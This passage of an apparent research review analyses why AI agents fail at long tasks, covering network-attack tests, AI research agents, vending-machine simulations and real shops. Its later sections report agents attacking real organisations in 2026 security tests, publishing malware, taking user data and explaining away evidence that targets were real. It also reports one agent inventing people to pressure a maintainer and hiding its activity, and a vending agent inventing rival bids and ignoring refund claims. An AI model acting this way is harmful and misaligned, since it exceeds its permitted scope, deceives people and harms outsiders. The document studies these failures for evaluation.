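Length could explain why strategy became the problem in the second scenario when agents had expert subtasks, but it does not explain why execution became the problem when agents wrote their own subtasks. Where the runs stopped explains that better.

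### Changing the tool and keeping the assumption

One error recurred in several forms. An agent obtained login details for an account in one part of the network and assumed they would work for a different account elsewhere. When the login failed, the agent kept this assumption and tried another tool or rewrote the command, which could not help if the details were not valid there.

Lohrasbi and colleagues count such changes as repetition. They count a response as meaningful adaptation only if the agent addresses the cause, for example by obtaining a missing prerequisite, gathering evidence that could distinguish between explanations, or adopting a substantially different strategy.

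Trying a second tool can be sensible at first. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a password is valid on a new machine, and that even a valid password would fail half the time because of faulty commands. After one failed login, the agent should be 67% sure, after three 33%, and after five 11%. This calculation treats the failures as independent, which is more reasonable if the agent uses different tools. The repeated failures are therefore useful evidence that the password is invalid, but an agent that blames each one on the latest tool ignores that evidence.

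The table shows how many judgments reported no meaningful adaptation in the compared runs.

| Mode | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Expert subtasks | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Model-written subtasks | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Full autonomy | 20 of 20 | 12 of 15 |

The low figure for expert subtasks in the first scenario may reflect how judges treat successful runs. Three of the four agents in that scenario succeeded, and judges who can see that a run succeeded may be more willing to call its last change meaningful. The second scenario suggests that a good sequence does not itself encourage agents to adapt, because the agents had an expert sequence there too and no judge reported meaningful adaptation.

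A sequence of subtasks shows an agent what to achieve next, but not which belief to question when a step fails. An agent can follow the sequence exactly and still keep trying to log in with an invalid password. Agents also don't always follow a plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that agents with a common design preserved the structure of their own plans in only 22–45% of runs.

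Human-labelled runs show a similar pattern. *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 360 attempts by three systems to exploit known software flaws. Two of the researchers labelled the 291 failed runs, and a third expert helped settle disagreements. In 66.7% of the failures, the system repeated an action, assumption or strategy that had already proved wrong. This label is broader than keeping a false assumption, because it also covers repeating a broken command.

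One of the systems, PentestGPT, organises its work in a tree of tasks, and a person runs its commands. The tree did not reliably keep it from pursuing bad paths. Repetition appeared in 52% of its failures with GPT-4.1 and 82% with GPT-5.1. In another system, PentestAgent, the share of failures with repetition fell from 76% to 39% with the same change of model. These percentages cover only failed runs, and both systems failed less often with GPT-5.1, so the remaining failures may involve harder tasks. Even so, the stronger model did not fix repetition in every system.

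The problem also occurs outside hacking. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents responded to a problem in some way in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error from the agents' beliefs or plans, and new plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents correct their beliefs and go on to succeed.

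### A run that did change strategy

Opus had one such success in the first scenario. It wrote a plan with 20 subtasks, one of which was to obtain the administrator's login details. After several failed attempts at that subtask, Opus abandoned it, found another way to gain access and read the protected file. It completed the other 19 subtasks.

Opus no longer needed the unfinished subtask, though it would have looked like a fatal gap on a fixed checklist. In the first scenario, five of the 20 judgments made with model-written subtasks reported some adaptation. Each run had five judges, so all five of those judgments probably came from this run.

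Opus evidently had the skill to carry out the second approach, and did so once it gave up on the first. If other agents had similar alternatives, better judgment about when to stop might have helped them succeed too, but the logs aren't enough to determine whether they had any. The run in which Opus changed approach took 82 minutes and 582,000 tokens, compared with 30 minutes and 162,000 tokens when it had the expert's subtasks.

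### When the validator is wrong

An agent's false beliefs can come from the validator as well as the orchestrator. In some runs, the validator accepted the creation of a file, the start of a process or a line of printed text as proof that a subtask had succeeded. The system could then plan its next steps around access it did not have, and might fail even if the orchestrator reasoned well from that point.

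Judges reported that the validator or another part of the framework contributed to the problem in 72–100% of judgments, depending on the setting. This category also includes stopping without a way to recover and failing to retry when a model's output had the wrong format, so the figures do not measure how often the validator was wrong.

In another assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how cautious the validator's explanations were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.92 when the validator declared failure and 0.70 when it declared success. These ratings do not measure whether the verdicts were correct.

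Mamun and colleagues checked every verdict by hand in the runs with expert subtasks and confirmed that the verdicts matched the intended success criteria. They did not do this for the other two modes, in which the models wrote their own success tests. But their paper also describes verification as a consistent weak point, with errors in both directions.

Other evidence supports trusting verdicts of failure more than verdicts of success. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined how ten agents checked their own work on command-line tasks. An agent's solution was wrong 93% of the time when it reported an error, but right only 52% of the time when it reported none. The agents detected 61% of their incorrect solutions and repaired about half of those. In the human-checked runs of Yu and colleagues, only 69 of the 132 successes the systems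 reported were valid.

Missed errors accumulate over a long attack. Suppose an agent attempts nine subtasks, gets each wrong 30% of the time, and has a validator that catches 61% of the errors. Each subtask then has about a 12% chance of leaving an undetected error. Even if the agent corrects every error the validator catches, about two runs in three will contain at least one undetected error.

A correct verdict from the validator helps only if the agent acts on it. In one run, Sonnet used 29 minutes and 133,000 tokens searching for login details. The validator correctly marked the subtask as incomplete, but the agent carried on as if it had the access it needed. It tried an old administrator password on a new machine, where it was not valid, and the run ended before the agent reached the goal.

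## AI research agents: choosing experiments and carrying them out

AI companies also test whether agents can do AI research, because agents that could improve AI systems might bring other dangerous capabilities sooner. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* gives cyberattacks as an example of such a capability and presents evidence that people would struggle to supervise the amount of research involved. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that a stolen model, or one that had copied itself out of its developer's control, could then improve itself. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*.

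Anthropic uses AI research as an early proxy for dangerous automated research in other fields. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show this.

In research, strategy means choosing what to try, a skill researchers often call "taste", and execution means making it work. Poor execution can lead to poor strategic choices, as when an agent drops a good idea because a bug in its code made the idea look bad.

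### Having people carry out a model's ideas

One way to judge a model's choices separately from its coding is to have people carry out its ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports a study in which 43 researchers carried out project ideas about language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Each participant named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing who had written it.

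The participants spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote a short paper about the results. Expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the projects. The table compares these scores with those other reviewers had given the ideas before they were carried out, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
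|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas initially scored higher but ended up lower, although with only 43 ideas the final difference could be due to chance.

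Random assignment makes this a test of the ideas, because skilled and unskilled participants were equally likely to receive either kind. Participants could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and their projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. However, participants with human ideas worked 19 hours longer on average, and six of the model's ideas included human evaluations that participants replaced with cheaper automatic ones. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the result.

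Reviewers who saw only an idea often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they saw that some methods barely beat a simple alternative, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs. They also judged experimental design more strictly, but they did so equally for the human ideas, which mostly kept their scores.

Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the model's ideas, those rated more exciting on paper tended to be rated less exciting once someone had tried them. Evaluators who rate an agent's attack plans by reading them could be misled in the same way. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark (August 2026) compares models' choices between safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. The same problem limits what we can learn from it, because a model could match the researchers' preferences and still choose projects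 that fail.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in 2024, and all the ideas were about prompting language models, so the scores are weak evidence about the judgment of current models.

### Varying the search and the operators

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) compared different scaffolds using the same language model. Their agents entered 22 competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a problem. An agent had 24 hours for each competition and won a medal if its entry would have ranked high enough among the human entries.

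The researchers divided the scaffold into two parts. The search policy chooses which earlier solution to work on next. The operators are instructions that have the language model draft a solution, repair a broken one or improve a working one. The researchers started from an existing agent, AIDE, whose greedy search always builds on the best-scoring solution so far. They also tried tree search, which sometimes returns to less promising solutions, and evolutionary search, which keeps a varied population of solutions and combines them.

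| Change | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Tree or evolutionary search, with AIDE's operators | about 40% | little or no change |
| New operators, with greedy search | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Tree search, with the new operators | 45.5% | about 47% |
| AIDE moved to the researchers' own computing environment | 35.2% | 45.9% |

The first three rows use the model DeepSeek R1, and the last uses OpenAI's o1-preview. Better search did not help while the operators stayed the same. Even with the new operators, tree search added less than two points, and with another model, o3, tree search won medals about as often as greedy search. The planner also mattered less than the executor in the network defence study. But the largest gain in the table came from the computing environment, which is not part of the agent's strategy or execution.

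The operators involve judgment as well as coding, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents had good enough judgment and needed only better coding. AIDE's drafting operator has the model write a short plan before it writes any code. The new operators included instructions to start with simple solutions and try complex ones later. They also showed the model only closely related earlier attempts, so that its ideas would vary more, and encouraged it to reason for longer. Any of these changes could lead it to choose better ideas. The experiment does show that choosing carefully among solutions achieves little when the process that produces them is weak.

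Agents also had trouble recognising their best work. They chose their final entry by its validation score, which they calculated on data set aside for checking, but the medals depended on a hidden test set. Submitting the solution with the best test score would have won medals in another 9–13% of attempts. Part of that gain would be luck, because the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the solution is.

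A follow-up, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), argues that noisy scoring had confounded the earlier finding about search. Its new system scores every solution on the same data, in a separate program, and hides the answers from the agent. After 24 hours, the full system's average leaderboard position was the 72nd percentile. It fell to the 57th without the scoring changes and to the 64th without evolutionary search. However, the version without evolutionary search started every attempt from scratch, so the comparison shows that agents benefit from building on earlier results, which AIDE's greedy search already did, but not that a more sophisticated search beats a greedy one.

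*FML-bench* (2026) suggests that the best search strategy depends on the problem. Across 18 research tasks, a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent. Greedy search tended to work better on tasks where many changes brought improvements, while broader search tended to work better where few did. An agent that switched to broader search when it stopped making progress did better than all six original agents.

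Newer systems have far surpassed the 2025 results. On a broader set of 30 competitions, Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the earlier system won medals in 26% of attempts and the new one in 72%. The new system used a newer model and eight GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing in AI research) instead of one. With the earlier system's model and one GPU, it won medals in 41%.

### Trying many ideas instead of choosing well

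An agent can make up for poor judgment if it can test many ideas and has a reliable score for identifying the good ones. Suppose only 5% of an agent's ideas work. If it tests 50 of them independently, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. An agent with better judgment, whose ideas work 30% of the time, has only a 30% chance if it can test just one. Without the score, the first agent would have to pick one of its 50 ideas at random, and its chance of success would be only 5%.

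Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which a language model proposes ideas in batches of 50 or 80. A model writes the code, software runs the experiments in parallel, and the results guide the next batch. One task was to improve a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems. Within ten rounds, the system raised the trained model's accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford graduate class had reached 68.8% on the same task.

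The other task was to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The system cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution on a long-running public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes. Trying many ideas was enough to match a good student but not to come near that result.

More trials did not always bring more progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best mathematics result in an early round, largely by tuning settings, and then stalled. Of the three models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds. Si and colleagues also used the experimental results to train a model to propose better ideas. The model's ideas improved on average, but its best idea did not, because the model settled on a few that were easy to implement.

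Their comparisons also show why it is hard to score an idea independently of the model that carries it out. On the mathematics task, 84% of Sonnet's ideas produced a valid result when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it.

Ranking ideas badly also matters less when experiments take little work. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read new research papers, then propose and rank five small experiments for each paper. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then carried out every experiment, whichever model had proposed it. They produced results for 412 of the 415 experiments, usually after less than half an hour of work.

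AI judges named an agent's top-ranked experiment the most valuable of its five 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. But they named the experiment the agent had written down first about as often, so the agents' rankings added little, if anything, to the order in which they had listed their ideas.

The agents knew that all five experiments would run, and they might rank them more carefully if the ranking decided which ones ran. Careful ranking was hardly needed, since an agent working alone could propose and run all five for about $15. Poor ranking of options would matter more in an attack on a defended network, where each extra attempt could alert the defender.

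### Comparing models' judgment with that of experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts while giving both the same help with execution. A model or a human expert acted as the "Researcher", who designed experiments and interpreted the results but wrote no code. Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the "Coder" for every Researcher. Each of the eight AI research tasks had a clear score and allowed up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

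Each model's multiplier measures its judgment by comparing how much computing the model and a human expert needed, as Researcher, to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier was 2. Averaged across tasks, OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert. On tasks of this kind, current models are now better than strong human researchers at choosing experiments.

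Opus 5.5 needed no new kinds of idea to do this. An AI labeller found no major component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 final submissions from 18 models, or in the human submissions. Most of the stronger submissions combined known methods.

Models also remained worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. The experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This probably did less harm than it would in ordinary research, because the score was quick to obtain and had little noise.

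To see how much the models relied on the score, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, both drops could be due to chance. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their own scores.

Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. When an agent isn't given a score, its strategy has to include deciding how to measure progress.

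### Research questions without a score

Many research questions have no score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to GPUs.

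The agents handled nearly all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed failing machines, and people had to repair only one bug in the scaffold. Before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve. But reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' first ideas, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods. It tried one, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent, which was working on a detector, rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then stopped looking and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

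AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, much as agents in the simulated network attacks changed tools but kept trying a password that did not work.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The new agent found more realistic data, but it still ran experiments too small to settle the question and made no original contribution. It used up its budget in just over two days. Since a different model and scaffold produced similar results, a fault in the first scaffold is unlikely to explain all of the failures.

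As a Researcher in *TasteVal*, where tasks had a clear score, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, close to that of the best human experts. On the two open questions, which had no such score, it gave up on good ideas too early and did not recognise when its evidence was weak. The tasks and scaffolds also differed, so the lack of a score may not explain the whole contrast. But an evaluator who had seen only the scored tasks would have had little reason to expect such poor judgment.

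Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report failure, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Companies have since released stronger models, including Opus 5.5, but nobody has yet shown whether the models' success on scored tasks carries over to questions like these.

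Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research. If most AI development is improving numbers a program can measure, agents could speed it up considerably without better judgment about open questions.

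## Agents that act on false beliefs about their situation

In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents working on open research questions dropped good ideas because they trusted weak tests. False beliefs can also ruin much easier work and lead a capable agent to attack targets it should have left alone. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each found that agents had attacked real organisations during security tests, in some cases while writing that their environment was simulated.

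### A business made of easy steps

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, tested whether agents could run a simulated vending machine for months. Each step is simple, so the test mostly measures how well an agent stays on course over a long run. It is also relevant to dangerous capabilities, because an AI system would need to acquire money in many scenarios where it causes serious harm.

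The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It looks up suppliers on the web, orders goods by email, and instructs a second agent that can stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula estimates sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

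Each model had five runs, and one person did the task once. These are some of the results:

| | Average net worth | Net worth in worst run | Fewest units sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0 |

Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs. Its worst run ended with $476, so the other failed run must have ended between $476 and $500. The three good runs therefore averaged about $3,375. With the same instructions, Sonnet either did far better than the human or earned almost nothing.

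Sonnet's failed runs lost at most $24 each. Someone running many copies could afford such losses, so the average result matters more than reliability for acquiring money. But most of the gains were in unsold stock. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than it started with. In its most valuable run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from storage.

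### The delivery that had not arrived

The failures usually began when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. When it placed an order, it received an email with an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date it told the second agent to stock the machine. Deliveries could come later in the day, and in those cases the second agent found nothing to stock and reported an error. The agent could have waited for the email that announces each delivery, or checked again later, but it tried to solve a problem that did not exist.

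In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It announced that the business had closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as theft, and tried to report it to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had kept its money. It was still sending legal threats after 77 days of fees.

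In o3-mini's worst run, the agent made the same mistake about a delivery, then spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in ordinary text instead of making them. The run went wrong because of a false belief, but by the end the agent was failing at execution.

One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered. It had been able to do the work all along, but it did nothing useful for hundreds of messages because it had decided that its business had failed. Then it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine, tried again, and made some sales.

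One sentence in the instructions telling agents to wait for the delivery email might have prevented many of these failures. If it had made both of Sonnet's failed runs go as well as the other three, Sonnet's average net worth would have risen from $2,218 to about $3,375 with no change in its skill. Backlund and Petersson did not try this, and it might not have been enough, because in Sonnet's other failed run the agent had not understood how to stock the machine. It blamed its poor sales on the location and began looking for a new one.

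### Whether a full memory was to blame

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and often does worse as that text gets longer. Backlund and Petersson's scaffold gave the agent only its latest 30,000 tokens, so older messages dropped out. The agent could save notes and look them up later, but Sonnet never read the long summaries it wrote every day.

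The researchers tested whether a full context window caused the failures by comparing the day each model's window filled with the day it stopped selling, averaged over its runs. Across nine models, the correlation was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled. The researchers concluded that longer input could not fully explain the failures.

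The correlation is weak evidence because it depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, although its memory did not fill until day 111. Excluding it raises the correlation across the other eight models to about 0.81. Even this does not show that a full memory stops sales, because each run was limited to 2,000 messages. A model that used many messages a day would both fill its memory and reach the end of its run sooner.

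Forgetting could also do harm once the context window is full, because each new message then pushes out an old one. Seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after that point.

In another experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with one of 10,000, so forgetting was probably not its main problem. The mistakes about deliveries could also happen early in a run. Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days, while its memory took an average of 51 days to fill, so the agent could probably still see the emails it had misunderstood. Memory limits are therefore a poor explanation for these early mistakes, though they may have contributed to the decline of longer runs.

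### Newer models and real shops

The current version of the test lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers, late or missing deliveries and customers who demand refunds, which give an agent more reason to check its beliefs. The score is now the year-end cash balance. TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 took first place in July 2026 with an average of $11,182 over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000.

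Newer models can clearly keep a business going for much longer. But *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark with several vending sites, points out that a final balance is little help in explaining why an agent fell short. Some of the conduct behind the high scores was also dishonest. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how Opus 5 invented rival bids to use on suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

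Agents have also run real shops, with less success. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), conducted with Andon Labs, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. By August 2025, agents were managing seven real vending machines, with more than $14,000 in sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Staff helped with physical work such as restocking.

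In 2026 Andon Labs gave a shop in San Francisco and $100,000 to Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules, which had been available all along.

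Luna's shop had made sales by August but no profit. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a more favorable account of a café in Stockholm, but it covered only the first two weeks. Real shops also depend on rent, location and human staff, so their losses are weaker evidence about an agent's beliefs than the simulated runs are.

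### Cyber tests on the real internet

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which far more capable agents acted on false beliefs. Each agent had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information, called a flag. The agents were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Their instructions also did not list which systems they were allowed to attack.

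| Model | What it wrote about its situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it could reach was simulated | Published malicious software in a public repository, then got into a security company's database |
| An internal research model | The internet was a replica, and nearby machines were part of the exercise | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | Downloaded users' data and deleted an account |
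| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines were part of the exercise | Took control of an outsider's system and read one person's data |

Unlike the vending agents, these agents kept working coherently. Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions to get its software published, and 15 outside machines installed it. The session timed out before the agent found the flag, so an evaluator who recorded only that result would have counted the run as a failure, even though the agent had done real damage with considerable skill.

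Anthropic first reported three of the incidents on July 30 and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September, the company thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and it judged their conduct misaligned in two respects. The models interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and they recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise.

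### Why a belief stays false

An agent may hold a false belief because it has no access to the relevant fact, never looks for it, or has seen the evidence and disregards it. These causes call for different tests, but a count of failures that lists only "false assumptions" combines them.

| What went wrong | Example | Test | Result that supports the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the information | A task does not say where to save a file | State the fact outright | The agent changes its plan and does well |
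| The agent fails to look | Luna does not consult its own policy | Tell the agent to check, without saying what it will find | The agent finds the fact and changes its plan |
| The agent disregards evidence | Mythos 5 explains away signs of the real internet | Plant a clear contradiction in what the agent reads | The agent sees the contradiction but keeps its plan |

Telling the agent the fact is not enough to distinguish the three cases, because it may correct the agent's belief in all of them. If evaluators had told Haiku that its goods were in storage, it might have stocked the machine, but they would not know why it had checked only once. Evaluators learn more if they start with the weakest help, such as telling the agent to check, and state the fact only if that fails.

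A failure can also move from one row to another. On the first morning, a vending agent that expects its goods has only failed to check whether they have arrived. Once the second agent reports an error, the first has evidence against its belief. The network agents that kept trying an invalid password also already had evidence against theirs.

### What changed when Anthropic edited the evidence

Anthropic restarted the models from midway through the incidents after changing what they had just read. It also questioned the models about their situation. These experiments closely resemble the tests in the table.

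Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results from the run, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of the results. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

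The comparison is not entirely fair to Mythos 5, because the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, and an agent has some reason to trust its instructions. Suppose the instruction makes an agent 95% sure that its surroundings are simulated, and each new piece of evidence is four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. If the pieces are independent, the agent's estimate of the chance that the internet is real should rise from 5% to 17% after one piece, 46% after two and 77% after three. An agent given this instruction could therefore reasonably discount the first odd result, but not hundreds of them.

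Soon after Mythos 5 decided to publish the software, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By about action 250, that share had fallen to around 15%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, planting clearer signs that it was on the real internet raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time, with or without the added evidence.

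Anthropic then added a line stating unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan after reading that line, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the software. If Anthropic had run only this test, Mythos 5 would have appeared merely to lack information.

The internal research model made more effort to find out whether the internet was real. It spent about 50,000 tokens on the question and wrongly concluded that the internet was a complete replica. It read 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy of the model read 66% of the same evidence that way. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5 because the model was considering the question at the time. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

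The research model later recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack, apparently having corrected its false belief. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would still have been attacking after 100 actions 57% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

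Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but acted on a different false belief, that it had permission. It assumed this because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target and its website was reachable. A planted record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of runs in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the site from 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining contact involved only reading. A direct message forbidding access stopped all contact.

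Opus 4.7 had therefore failed to look into the important question of whether it was allowed to act on the target. It questioned who owned the target or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether that covered a real company's systems, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had no permission.

### Where mistaken belief does not explain the conduct

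In Anthropic's experiment, making Mythos 5 doubt its false belief did not change its conduct, which suggests that the belief was not the whole explanation. An agent that judges the odds correctly can still be reckless. If it takes a harmful action whenever it thinks there is a 5% chance that the target is real, it will hit a real target about once in 20 times.

Mythos 5 also seemed to continue partly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that the agent should deal only with systems named in its task. The agent stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it. The agent had the same information in both cases, so ignorance can't explain the difference.

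Some of the agents had no good way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, realised the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and attacked an outsider's system in the meantime. Anthropic later gave the internal research model a way to end its task without penalty if the environment had failed. That model always took this option within four turns when restarted from the point where it found that its original target had shut down. When restarted from the later point where it was considering whether the internet was real, it took the option within ten turns 40% of the time. The option therefore prevented many attacks without correcting any belief about the internet.

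The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, but, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

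In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This doesn't prove the agent knew the maintainer was real, since it might have done the same with a fictional maintainer in an exercise. AISI describes its evidence about what the agent believed as "a mixed picture".

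AISI found that in a number of runs, faulty instructions from its own staff led the agent to wrongly believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. Correct instructions might have kept some of those agents within scope, but in other runs, agents went beyond it even though they had the instructions they needed. Comparing how often agents exceeded the scope with faulty and with correct instructions would show how much the false belief contributed.

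AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering (tricking people into helping) or to use the internet only for limited purposes. An agent that knew exactly where it was could therefore still have misjudged what it was allowed to do. Evaluators need to test separately whether an agent believes a target is real and whether it believes it is allowed to attack that target.

### Testing newer models

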